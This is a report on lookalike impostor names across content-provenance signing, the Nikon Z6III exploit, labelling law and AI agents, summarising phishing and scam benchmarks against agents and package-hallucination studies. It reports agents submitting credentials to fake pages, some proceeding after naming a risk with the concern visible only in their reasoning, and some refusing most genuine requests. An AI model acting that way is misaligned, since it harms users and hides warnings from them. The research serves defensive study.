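| Impostor, if IPTC admitted it | Untrusted | Trusted: Marlow Herald News |
| Impostor, using a conforming photo app | Trusted: the app's maker | Trusted: the app's maker |

The first row is a problem for the newspaper because C2PA's own list covers certificates for conforming products, and the newspaper's certificate is for signing documents. The specification recommends that validators let people add other lists, but a validator that offers only C2PA's list will give the same result for the real paper and the impostor.

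If someone's validator does use IPTC's list, the result depends on whether the signer has been admitted to it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verify tool known certificate list* describes a web page for checking files that shows the certificate owner's name and the signing time if the certificate is known, and a notice if it is not. The impostor's name would appear there only if IPTC had admitted the impostor to its list.

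The rule on common names wouldn't keep the impostor out, because "Marlow Herald News" is a different string from "Marlow Herald". IPTC's staff would have to notice the resemblance, which is likely enough while the list is short. The rule may also have a gap, because according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's instructions, the Verify tool displays the organisation name rather than the common name. Two companies with the same legal name in different countries could therefore use different common names and still look identical on screen, though IPTC's vetting might catch this.

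In the last row, the impostor types "Marlow Herald" into the author field of an ordinary photo app, and the app's maker signs the file, so the impostor doesn't need to join any list. Under C2PA's display guidance, viewing software should separate what a device recorded from what a person entered, with labels such as "Entered by the creator". Without the label, a copied name would appear next to a genuine mark of trust.

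The specification also allows something close to a petname. A validator may let users keep an "address book" of certificates they have decided to trust, which must start empty. A reader who had added the newspaper's certificate would see the difference at once, whatever the public lists contained. But each entry covers only one certificate, so the reader would have to add the replacement when the newspaper renewed it.

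### What people make of the labels

C2PA recommends showing provenance in stages, starting with a small icon. The signer's name appears in a summary that the user opens, and Chrome's experiment with EV certificates suggests few people will look there.

*Signals of Provenance* (2025) found a similar pattern in interviews about labels on AI-made media with 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision. Both sighted participants and those with visual impairments often overlooked the labels that platforms put in menus and relied on titles and comments instead. The study is small and can't show how often this happens, but titles and comments are free text that an impostor controls.

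People react to labels they see. Gamage and colleagues assigned 911 participants to one of ten label designs or to a group without labels. According to the summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), every design made people more likely to think AI had made or edited the content. Trust in the label varied with the design, and the labels didn't change how people engaged with posts.

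The 2025 study then surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU to look for side effects of the labels. It paired true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. Participants relied too much on the labels. They became less willing to believe true claims beside a labelled AI image, and more willing to believe false claims beside an unlabelled human-made one. The label on the image affected how they judged the text, which may have had a different source.

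Pennycook and colleagues tested the underlying inference more directly in an older experiment. They showed 5,271 people news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. People rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because a missing warning no longer suggested that somebody had checked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) applies this to AI labelling rules that cover only synthetic content, and suggests labelling human-made content too. Its participants saw both kinds of label and had four seconds to view each face, longer than people give most items in a feed.

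Feng and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing Content Credentials. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with provenance details beside them. The details made people doubt deceptive images, especially composites. But when the provenance was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest images. People could likewise disbelieve honest images from a small newspaper whose certificate isn't on the validator's list.

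How strongly a missing signature suggests a fake depends on how many honest pictures are signed. Suppose 5% of honest pictures and 1% of fakes are signed. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which barely changes them. If 90% of honest pictures were signed, the factor would be 0.99/0.10, or about 10. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect people to grow more suspicious of unsigned media as signing spreads. They point out that this could discredit people who film human rights abuses without the right equipment.

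A signature doesn't guarantee that content is true, however widely signing is adopted, and even an accurate label can mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. Viewing software that displays only "AI-modified" helps the attacker pass off a real event as fake, while software that also displays the original and the edited region lets people see how little changed.

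None of these experiments tested whether people can tell one signer's name from a similar one.

### The Nikon case

In 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, soon found that the camera's multiple exposure mode could combine a signed and an unsigned photo into a single authenticated file. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported.

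The suspension stopped only new certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes what Horshack did next:

1. Horshack generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane.
2. Horshack converted it to Nikon's own raw file format and grafted it onto a file from a second Z6III that didn't have Content Credentials.
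3. Horshack loaded that file into the first camera as part of a multiple exposure.
4. The camera signed the result, an exact digital copy of the AI image.

Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

A real Nikon camera signed the picture with a real Nikon certificate, but the claim that the camera had photographed the scene was false. Nobody imitated a name. A perfect trust list would still have accepted the picture, and someone who had saved Nikon's certificate in their address book would also have been fooled. Revoking the certificate is the right remedy for this kind of failure, but revocation does little about a lookalike whose certificate is accurate.

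Revocation didn't work well in this case either. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that Adobe's inspection tool still reported a picture signed this way as valid after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revoked certificates, and its specification treats a skipped check as informational, not as a failure.

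Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and the validator didn't detect the change because the phone had left that part of the file out of the hash. They think people shouldn't yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right for high-stakes pictures, at least until validators have to check for revocation.

### Article 50 and the signer's name

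Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The article doesn't require either group to name the provider, the model or the person who used it.

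The European Commission published a code of practice on these duties in June 2026. The code is voluntary, so it can't add a legal duty to name anyone, though Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). A provider that complies by using Content Credentials will still name itself in the certificate, while one that uses only a watermark may not name anybody.

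California's AI Transparency Act goes further. Young and colleagues explain that it requires AI-made media to carry a hidden disclosure with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the date. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. Young and colleagues warn that this could include older kinds of unsigned metadata that anyone can edit, so platforms might display whatever name an impostor had typed. Even an accurate disclosure would name the AI provider, not the newspaper the picture supposedly came from.

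### The evidence for lookalike signers

Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of a validator trusting a media file that an impostor signed under a lookalike name. The newsroom example is an inference from the rules on certificates, lists and displays, and from what happened with company names on the web. Young and colleagues expect false attribution attacks, but that category covers forged and stolen credentials as well as similar names.

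The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Few publishers sign their pictures, and few readers check, so an impostor gains little by signing. Someone posing as the Marlow Herald can post an unsigned picture with the paper's logo, just as most phishing sites never needed an EV certificate. Impostors could gain more by signing if platforms start to show signers' names prominently. IPTC and C2PA both publish their lists, so researchers could compare the names on them now, before impostors have much reason to apply.

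## When an AI agent reads the name instead of a person

Most of the lookalikes so far worked by fooling a person. An agent avoids this problem when it already has the right address and ordinary code compares the names character by character, because that code will never confuse `marlowpumps.example` with `marlowpumps-billing.example`. The problem remains when a language model has to judge whether an unfamiliar name looks right, which many of the jobs people give to agents require.

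### Comparing a name and judging a name

Payment software that has the supplier's domain on file can use ordinary code to compare domains, as passkeys and password managers do, so a lookalike domain doesn't help an impostor.

A language model, by contrast, receives the address as a few words of text among many others and generates whatever action its training makes likely. Nothing in that process forces it to compare the address with anything. Even when instructed to, it may skip the comparison or get it wrong, which a line of code won't do. Often it also has no known address to compare against. If a user forwards an invoice from a new supplier, or asks an agent to sign in at a link from an email, the model can only judge whether the name seems plausible, as a person would.

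A model that receives an address as text can, at least in principle, detect a homograph that people can't see. On screen, `rnarlowpumps` looks like the real name in many fonts, but the text contains an r and an n instead of an m. A model that works only from screenshots doesn't have this advantage.

### Fake logins and their genuine twins

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on fake login pages for 15 invented services, including banks, shops and government offices. Each fake page was paired with a genuine one for the same service, with the same kind of request but the correct address. The models could open pages and submit forms in a local simulation, and they received each page's address, words and form fields as text.

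Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents two tasks. In the login task, a user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the inbox task, the agent sorted a set of emails, one of which asked for some action on an account, and the user never mentioned signing in. The researchers counted a leak whenever the agent submitted any of the user's account details to a fake page, and a refusal whenever it submitted nothing to a genuine page.

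| Model | Login task: leaked | Login task: refused genuine | Inbox task: leaked | Inbox task: refused genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
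| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

For Llama, every figure after the first is an average of its results under four kinds of safety guidance. Llama and Qwen, small models that anyone can download and run, did worst.

Every model leaked less in the inbox task but left far more genuine requests undone. An agent that ignored all email would score 0% for leaks and 100% for refusals, and Opus 4.8 came close to that. The refusal figures for this task are harder to interpret because nobody had asked the agent to sign in to anything, and some users would be glad that it didn't.

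### Which wrong addresses the models caught

Each fake page had one of eight flaws. Six of the flaws were wrong addresses. In the other two, the domain was right, but the page lacked encryption or showed a certificate warning. The table gives leak rates in the login task.

| Flaw | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
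| Misspelled domain | 6.2% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 68.7% | 75.0% |
| Homograph | 0.0% | 15.6% | 21.9% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Wrong ending | 34.4% | 43.8% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Misleading subdomain | 9.4% | 21.9% | 28.1% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Numeric address, no name | 6.2% | 34.4% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 93.8% |
| Domain of a different service | 15.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 59.3% | 81.2% |
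| Right domain, certificate warning | 0.0% | 9.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Right domain, no encryption | 87.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 84.3% | 81.2% |
| Average of the six wrong addresses | 12.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 64.0% | 75.0% |

Missing encryption inflates the overall leak rates. It is a real weakness, because someone on the same network could read the password, but it doesn't involve an impostor using a lookalike name. It accounts for more than half of Sonnet 5's leaks. The last row better measures how the models handle lookalikes, and their results there range from fairly good to very poor.

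Sonnet 5 never fell for a homograph and rarely fell for a misspelling. In the 2006 study by Dhamija and colleagues, a homograph fooled nearly everyone. The comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a model reading text has an advantage over people in spotting homographs.

The wrong ending was much harder to catch, and it fooled Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini more often than any other wrong address. Nothing in such a name is misspelled, so a model can catch it only by knowing the right ending, which it couldn't have learned in training because the services were invented. Ahmed and colleagues did not test affixes such as `marlowpumps-billing.example`. Impostors like affixes because they also contain no error, so models would probably find them about as hard as the wrong ending.

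The two GPT models each leaked at almost the same rate for every wrong address. This suggests that whether they checked the address at all mattered more than how good the imitation was. Each flaw appeared in only 32 fake logins, so a single case moves a rate by about three percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little.

### Supplying the right domain

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the help the agents got. With no help, the agent had no record of the right domain. In another version, it received the official domain and an instruction not to enter a password unless the site's domain matched it exactly. In a third, it had a tool that compared an address with the official domain. Each cell gives the leak rate, then the refusal rate, in the login task.

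| Model | No help | Domain and instruction | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 12.5% / 1.0% | 12.5% / 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 12.0% / 0.0% | 12.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.5% | 14.1% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 22.4% / 1.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% | 20.3% / 1.6% |
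| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0.0% | 39.1% / 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 71.9% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 23.4% |

For most models, knowing the right domain cut both leaks and refusals, because the agent no longer had to guess. The two Claude models still leaked in 12.5% of cases, or one in eight. One flaw in eight was missing encryption on the correct domain, which comparing names cannot detect. If that explains the leaks, these models leaked almost nothing to lookalike addresses once they knew the right one.

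The smaller models show why having a model compare addresses isn't equivalent to having code do it. Llama still leaked the password in 62.5% of fake logins when it had the checking tool. The tool could flag the wrong address, but nothing stopped the agent from submitting the password anyway.

General advice was much less effective. A prompt that told the agent to act safely and use good judgement left GPT-5-mini with a leak rate of 70.3%, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it than without. A cautious user had more effect. When the user asked the agent to check the link before signing in, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but it also failed to sign in at 46.9% of genuine sites, where it had refused none before.

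An agent can avoid the fake page and still leave the user's work unfinished. In a third task, the user had a real matter to handle, such as a bill, but the email about it was fake. The agent could find the right address in the user's account records or in an earlier genuine email. Ahmed and colleagues counted a recovery if the agent signed in at the right address and sent nothing to the fake one. Across 672 such cases, the recovery rate was 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, 13.5% for Qwen, 13.1% for Gemini, 8.2% for Llama, 6.3% for Sonnet 5, 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0% for Opus 4.8.

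A recovery rate of zero sounds worse than it is. Across all 768 cases, Opus 4.8 leaked nothing and reported the problem in 722, which many people would want from an assistant with access to their bank account. GPT-5-mini recovered most often, but it also leaked in 10.4% of cases. It recovered more often when the account records held the full link (38.1%) than when it had to find the domain in an old email (17.3%). An old email is also a less reliable reference in practice, since an impostor could have sent it too.

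### Recognising a scam and acting on it

Checking an address is only part of avoiding fraud. To test fraud in general, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages for *ScamWorld*. The sites included fake shops, investment schemes and advance-fee loans, and most didn't depend on a lookalike name. Every rebuilt site showed at least one sign of fraud before the final step, such as paying, but the researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites because the collected pages had none.

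Agents built on six models took the final step on between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scam sites. They completed 94–100% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, instead of giving them a task, the models recognised 88–100% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

That doesn't prove that the agents knew at the time, because a direct question tells a model what to look for. But the record of their actions suggests that some did. In 220 (45%) of the 492 runs in which a site deceived the agent, the agent named a specific risk on that site and went ahead anyway. In 164 of those runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a user who read its messages would have seen no warning. Agents that voiced a concern but went ahead mostly cited the user's request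 as the reason. For example, some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

In ScamWorld, agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those aimed at passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The 2% figure seems hard to reconcile with the leak rates in CredLeakBench. The models differed, but differences between the pages probably explain more of the gap. ScamWorld sites contained suspicious content, whereas most of CredLeakBench's fake login pages looked right except for the address. Agents seem to examine a page's content more critically than its address.

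When Wu and colleagues hid the address from three of the models, the deception rate rose by only about two percentage points. Just 3.2% of the responses that flagged a site gave the address alone as the reason. The researchers also ran 100 tests in which two models could visit other websites. Neither did, though searching for the real company would have been the obvious way to find its proper domain.

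Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams, cut deception by 24 points and lowered completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. The warning probably worked better than the general advice in CredLeakBench because the pages contained clues that a more alert agent could find.

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, more directly examined the gap between suspecting a scam and acting on that suspicion. They built 91 scam sites and gave four models a user's social security number, payment card and password. With no privacy guidance, the agents submitted at least one of these details in 72.7% of sessions, and the rate ranged from 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Prompting the agents to consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything lowered the overall rate to 49.4%.

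Even with that prompt, agents that had called a site suspicious still submitted critical details in 35.9% of sessions. Roy and colleagues had said in advance that a rate of 10% or less would count against their claim that recognition doesn't reliably stop submission. Agents that had raised no suspicion submitted them 30.2 points more often, so noticing helped, but not reliably.

Models that can identify phishing pages almost perfectly when asked may still carry out the scam when they act as agents with email, a browser and stored passwords, according to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*. 1Password, which sells a password manager, built the benchmark around this gap.

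An AI agent may describe the problem accurately and still submit the form. This differs from the failure that Schechter and colleagues found in 2007, when bank customers mostly overlooked a missing security indicator.

### Persuasive emails

The wording of an impostor's message can matter as much as the name on it. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested only the wording. Its agents received an email's sender, subject, text and links, and chose what to do with the email. The companies and people were fictional, so the results don't show how agents respond to lookalike names of real firms.

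Six agents caught every phishing email in a sample from older public collections. Tan and colleagues then used one model to write new emails and another to improve the writing instructions, based on which emails the agents missed. Using what they learned, they wrote a single set of instructions and tried the resulting emails on nine other agents:

- Five agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, caught 91–100% of the phishing emails and did what the emails asked in 0–9% of cases.
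- Four agents caught 0–9% and complied with 45–91%. These were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max.

Each agent saw only 20 emails, 11 of them phishing, and the researchers scored its chosen action and draft reply without sending anything. The difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance. But an agent could score well despite poor judgement, since GPT-5.6 also reported five of the nine genuine emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, catching all 11 phishing emails and reporting one genuine email.

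The emails that agents missed tended to present the request as the next step in work already under way. Emails that relied on authority or urgency were easier to catch. Fake invoices may therefore be hard to catch, because a request from `marlowpumps-billing.example` about an order the customer really placed would look like ordinary work.

### Older tests

Two earlier tests on older models gave more alarming results. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, tested Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can act for its user. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that researchers told Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. On some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking. On others, it refused or left the checkout to the user.

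Guardio also sent an email from a new ProtonMail account, posing as a Wells Fargo manager, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link without checking it and prompted the user to enter a login. The user never saw the sender's address, so they had no chance to catch the lookalike themselves. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it made, so its tests show that these failures could happen but not how often.

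In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on 61,845 links to known malicious domains. They left the domains unchanged and put reassuring words in the subdomain, the path after the domain, or the parameters at the end. The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links. When a model accepted too few links, the researchers rewrote them until more got through, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to an average.

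These links use the misleading-subdomain trick and two variations of it. None of them tests a lookalike registered domain, and a model that followed Mohan's advice to read only the registered domain would have ignored the reassuring words. In CredLeakBench, the misleading subdomain still fooled Sonnet 5 in 9.4% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 21.9%, compared with 81.2% for the small Llama model. The tests differ too much for their results to show progress, but the best newer models are clearly far from the near-total acceptance that Kong and colleagues found in some older models.

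### Package names that models invent

Coding models create a version of this problem in which an attacker doesn't need to imitate an existing name. A model sometimes recommends a software package that doesn't exist, and anyone can then register that name on npm or PyPI. The next programmer who follows the same recommendation installs the stranger's code. The installer matches names exactly and fetches the package the programmer requested, but the model had already supplied the wrong name. Seth Larson, who works on security for Python, suggested the term "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

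In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often AI models recommend software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and collected 2.23 million package recommendations. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) were for nonexistent packages, with 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

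An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model repeats it, so Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur by running the same prompt several times.

Checking against a list of existing packages doesn't solve the problem of invented names. *Package Hallucinations* (2025) points out that once an attacker registers an invented name, it is on the list and passes the check. The paper also reports a gap like the one in the scam tests. Some models confidently recommended packages they had invented, but could identify about 80% of them as fictitious when asked.

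Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the measurement on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. DeepSeek, an open model, was no worse than the commercial ones. Earlier versions of the study gave 4.6–6.1%, which Churilov corrected in November 2026 after checking every name against the live registries. Smaller models still do much worse. The eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended.

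All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so someone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Of these, 54 are one edit away from a registered package name. Some may be garbled versions of real names, but the two registries hold about five million names, so many strings are close to a registered name by chance.

Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting invented names on a large scale. Of 2,282 such names, strangers had registered 25 (1.1%) about six months later, and one of the 25 carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some registrations may be defensive. Churilov's list of shared names was also accidentally public for most of that time, and registrations didn't visibly increase, though the study could have detected only a large increase. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that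 had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

It is less clear how many people install such packages. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) reports that a security researcher registered a name that models often invent as a harmless empty package, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads were probably automatic copies, as with npm's `crossenv`. But the name also appeared in the installation instructions for a large technology company's public code, where people could copy it without asking a model.

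## Proposed remedies for agents, tested against the earlier record

Companies and standards bodies have proposed five main remedies against impostor agents: checking the legal identity behind an agent, screening names at registration, paying only known contacts, finding and removing impostors, and limiting what a single payment can do. Email, the web and software stores have tried versions of all five.

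To test each remedy, suppose an agent at `invoices.marlowpumps-billing.example` sends a customer's payment agent the $50,000 invoice in the name of Marlow Pumps. The sending agent has a valid certificate, an ANS registration and the display name "Marlow Pumps Invoicing". Most of the remedies work much better if the customer has paid the real firm for years than if it is about to pay the firm for the first time.

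### Verified legal identity

The foundation that oversees the LEI wants companies to extend the verifiable form, the vLEI, to their agents. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper, describes an Agent Mandate Credential that would work like this:

1. The company holds a vLEI, and its finance director holds a signed credential for that role.
2. The finance director signs a mandate for the payment agent. It states which actions the agent may take, the spending limit, the permitted counterparties and an expiry date.
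3. The agent attaches the whole chain of credentials to each payment instruction.
4. The payment provider checks the signatures, checks that nobody has revoked the mandate, and checks that the payment falls within it.

This chain proves that the customer's finance director authorised the payment agent, but it doesn't identify the supplier, so the agent could still pay an impostor. To catch an impostor, the payment agent would have to demand a similar chain from the agent that sent the invoice. GLEIF expects agents to check each other this way, but its design for a supplier-payment pilot relies on a list of approved suppliers instead.

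The idea has support outside GLEIF. Hood (2026) submitted an individual internet draft in October that ties agents to an LEI through vLEI credentials. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a prototype GLEIF tested with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. That project concerned financial data, and GLEIF presents AI agents as a further use. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that the law already assigns responsibility for agents, but that there is no way to prove at machine speed which organisation stands behind one.

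EV certificates were meant to offer similar assurance on the web, but the second "Stripe, Inc" showed that companies in different jurisdictions can truthfully hold the same name. An LEI improves on this because each company has its own code, so the payment agent can compare codes and ignore names. That works well if Marlow Pumps put its LEI in the contract. A customer who knows only the firm's name might look it up, find two companies called Marlow Pumps and not know which one makes the pumps.

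Requiring legal identity also burdens small operators more. An LEI holder pays to renew the code each year, and the holder's address is public. This will hardly matter to a manufacturer, but it might to a volunteer who publishes a free agent or a sole trader who works from home. Customers could reduce the burden by asking for legal identity only for transactions above a certain sum.

### "Know Your Agent"

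The phrase "Know Your Agent" echoes the Know Your Customer rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, proposes three checks on every request that matters:

1. Check the digital signature of whoever runs the agent.
2. Check that the person behind the agent allowed this exact action, and that the permission is still in force.
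3. Apply the organisation's own limits, such as a spending cap.

Loosemore wrote mainly about agents that act for customers, where a service needs to know, for example, whether the customer really asked to cancel a contract. With an invoice, the agent acts for the sender, and the customer has to check it. An impostor runs its own agent and can sign any permission the agent needs, so it passes the first two checks, and only the customer's own limits can still stop it.

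Loosemore warns that no single badge will make an agent trustworthy. Many agents will carry no badge because they work inside a person's own browser and look like that person to the service. The briefing's diagram nevertheless includes the rule "No signature, no entry". A service that followed this rule would turn away unsigned agents that admit to being software but let in agents that pass for people. The limits in the third check cover both groups.

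Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further in *How to Count AIs* and propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so a victim could trace a bad contract to human owners. This would help mostly after a fraud. Someone with a borrowed identity could still own an A-corp called Marlow Pumps Billing with a genuine certificate.

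### Screening and disputes at registration

An agent registry could compare each new domain and display name with those it already lists, as PyPI does for package names. The ANS draft leaves name allocation and disputes to a future paper, so it does not require this check.

Cost need not rule out human review, because a program can choose which names a person sees. The package-name tool that Taylor and colleagues tested raised a warning on at most 0.5% of installs. At that rate, the 1,000 registrations an hour that Courtney and colleagues plan for would give staff at most five names to review each hour, or 25 minutes of work at five minutes each. The rate for agents would probably be higher, since a rule that catches affixes will also flag honest distributors. Even at 5%, staff would spend about four hours on each hour's registrations, which a large company could afford.

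Registries could also reserve famous names and give badges to operators they have vetted. A reserved list would protect PayPal but not a little-known pump maker, and it wouldn't cover variants with an added prefix or suffix unless the registry reserved those too. A badge would help only if the registry checked whether the operator's name resembled another before awarding it.

Some names will be in dispute whatever the screening rule, and domain names offer a model for settling them. ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999. Anyone who registers a domain under .com, or most other endings that don't belong to a country, agrees to it. A trademark owner who wants to take a domain has to prove that:

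- the domain is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark
- the registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name
- the registrant registered the domain, and is using it, in bad faith.

Under the last two conditions, a panel could let an honest distributor keep `marlowpumps-spares.example` but order the impostor to hand over `marlowpumps-billing.example`, a distinction a spelling rule can't make. Marlow Pumps wouldn't need a registered trademark, but without one it would have to show that customers connect the name with the firm.

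UDRP would need changes to work for agents. A case usually takes about two months and costs at least $1,500 at the World Intellectual Property Organization, one of the bodies that hear them. The policy also covers only registered domains. A bank that complained about one of the 163,500 agents at `helpagent.club` would be asking a panel to take away the whole platform's domain, and the policy doesn't cover a copied display name at `qx71.example`.

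Agent registries could write a rule that covers display names and let a panel suspend an agent while it considers the case. ICANN has a faster procedure of this general kind for newer domain endings, Uniform Rapid Suspension, which gives the registrant 14 days to reply and handles only clear cases. A firm could abuse suspension before a hearing to get a competitor's agent suspended during a busy week. A deposit that complainants lose if they act in bad faith would discourage this, but also some small firms with real complaints.

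### Lists of known contacts

A payment agent doesn't have to judge resemblance if it pays only parties on a list. The list might hold a person's petnames, a bank customer's approved payees or a company's approved suppliers. GLEIF's mandates can name the permitted counterparties. Mohan recommends that people do something similar for anything involving money, by ignoring the link and either typing the known address or opening a saved bookmark.

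Password managers already work this way for logins. Since the smaller models in CredLeakBench often submitted passwords to the wrong site even with a checking tool, software that can refuse the payment needs to enforce the list.

GLEIF describes such a design from the security company Terminal 3. An AI model plans the work, while a separate program on secured hardware holds the credentials, applies the rules and signs the payment. The design treats the model as untrusted, so an impostor who deceives the model still has to get past the list.

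Somebody has to run that program. GLEIF weighs five candidates, including itself:

| Who runs the check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's bank | Has a regulator, and already checks for sanctions | Banks have been slow to build systems for agents |
| The payment network | Can build the check into the payment | Unclear regulation across borders; everyone has to trust one provider |
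| An identity network, such as GLEIF | Neutral between banks and networks | Doesn't yet exist at working scale |
| A payment startup | Quick to set up | Repeats work that others already do |
| The customer | Most control over its data and rules | Too demanding for small firms |

The customer or its bank is best placed to catch a lookalike, because they know whom the customer has paid before. A payment network knows which merchants it has approved, but it can't tell from that which one this customer means to pay.

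Adding a supplier or changing its details is the hard part. An impostor can write, "We have moved our billing to `marlowpumps-billing.example`", and real firms do move their billing. Staff can check by calling a number from the signed contract, or ask for a notice signed with the supplier's old key. A shared company list also makes each decision matter more, because if one employee adds the impostor, every agent in the company will trust it.

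### Monitoring and takedown

Marlow Pumps could watch the ANS log for its own name, as it could watch the public logs of web certificates. The sample ANS entry that Courtney and colleagues give lists the agent's display name beside its domain, so a search could find "Marlow Pumps Invoicing" at `qx71.example`. Certificate logs list only domains, so the same search there would miss it.

ANS also has a procedure for removing agents:

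1. Monitoring services publish signed reports of agents whose live records no longer match the log.
2. A registration authority waits until enough services have reported the same problem, then checks the evidence itself.
3. The authority publishes a suppression notice, and discovery services drop the agent from their listings.

Unlike revocation, suppression can be reversed. Courtney and colleagues want monitors to detect a changed DNS record within 24 hours, and they want a revoked certificate to show as revoked within five minutes.

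This procedure wouldn't remove the impostor, whose records match the log. Every report must include cryptographic proof, and cryptography can't prove that one name is too similar to another. The registration authority would need a separate ground for suppression, based on a person's judgement, and the draft doesn't provide one.

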